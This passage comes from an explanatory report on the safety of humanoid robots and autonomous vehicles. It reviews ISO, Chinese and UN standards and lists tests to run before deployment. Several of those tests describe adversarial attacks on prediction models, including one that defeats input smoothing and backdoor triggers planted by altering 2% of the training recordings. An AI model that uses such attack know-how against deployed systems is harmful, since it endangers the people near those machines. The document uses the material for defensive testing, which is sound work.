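It is unclear whether walking oddly on purpose would count as a foreseeable attack, but each published experiment makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that it wouldn't.

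The technical standards that apply to a robot depend on where it works. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers industrial robots and excludes places open to the public. A robot in a hotel lobby would come under ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which addresses physical contact with people. By mid-2026, its new edition had reached the final draft stage. The draft standard for self-balancing robots was at an earlier stage and covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

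China is moving quickly to set standards for humanoid robots. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that its market regulator recently approved six national standards, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan for at least 100 by 2028, including standards for testing and safety governance.

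A United Nations body adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars in June 2026. They take effect in January 2027 and require testing, audited safety management, monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). These requirements will help against misleading movements only if manufacturers include such movements in their tests.

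Research on humanoid safety has similar gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most addressed physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity or standards.

### What to test and record before deployment

The experiments suggest several tests for a developer to run before a robot or vehicle meets the public:

- **The whole machine, with live replanning.** Replanning roughly halved some of the accidents in AdvDO's simulations, so a forecast error alone is a poor measure of danger. The people in the test should also be able to react, which recorded traffic cannot do.
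- **Chosen and random changes of the same size.** Testing D-Pool with noise alone would have missed most of its predicted collisions.
- **Attacks designed for the defence.** Smoothing the input protected D-Pool less well once the attack allowed for it.
- **Failures to act.** One attack on vehicle forecasts delayed the recognition of a lane change by 2.5 seconds. Developers should measure late or missing reactions separately from unnecessary ones, because an average can hide them.
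- **Altered data in the safety monitor.** If the monitor and the prediction model share a sensor, testers should alter the input to both at once.
- **Every tool and setting.** A force limit that is adequate for a padded hand is not adequate for a knife, and a safety filter's settings may suit one room but not another.
- **People who were not in the training data.** The SBU recordings have the same seven participants throughout, and SARL had never met a pedestrian who stood still. The testers should include people with unusual gaits and people who use walking aids.
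- **Movements that people perform themselves.** Backdoor triggers worked somewhat less often when people performed them than in edited recordings.
- **The source of the training data.** Altering 2% of the recordings was enough to plant a reliable trigger in action classifiers, so developers should record where each recording came from and who changed it.

For each test, the developer should keep the raw sensor data, tracked positions, forecast, chosen plan, any intervention by a safety limit, and the software versions. Without the raw data, an investigator can't tell whether a person moved strangely or someone altered the record. The Machinery Regulation will require certain autonomous machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year after collection, but a decision log without the sensor data might not be enough to tell.

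The number of safety interventions is worth tracking even when nobody gets hurt. If a model wrongly predicts a punch and a force limit reduces the robot's response to a gentle push, the error won't appear in accident statistics.
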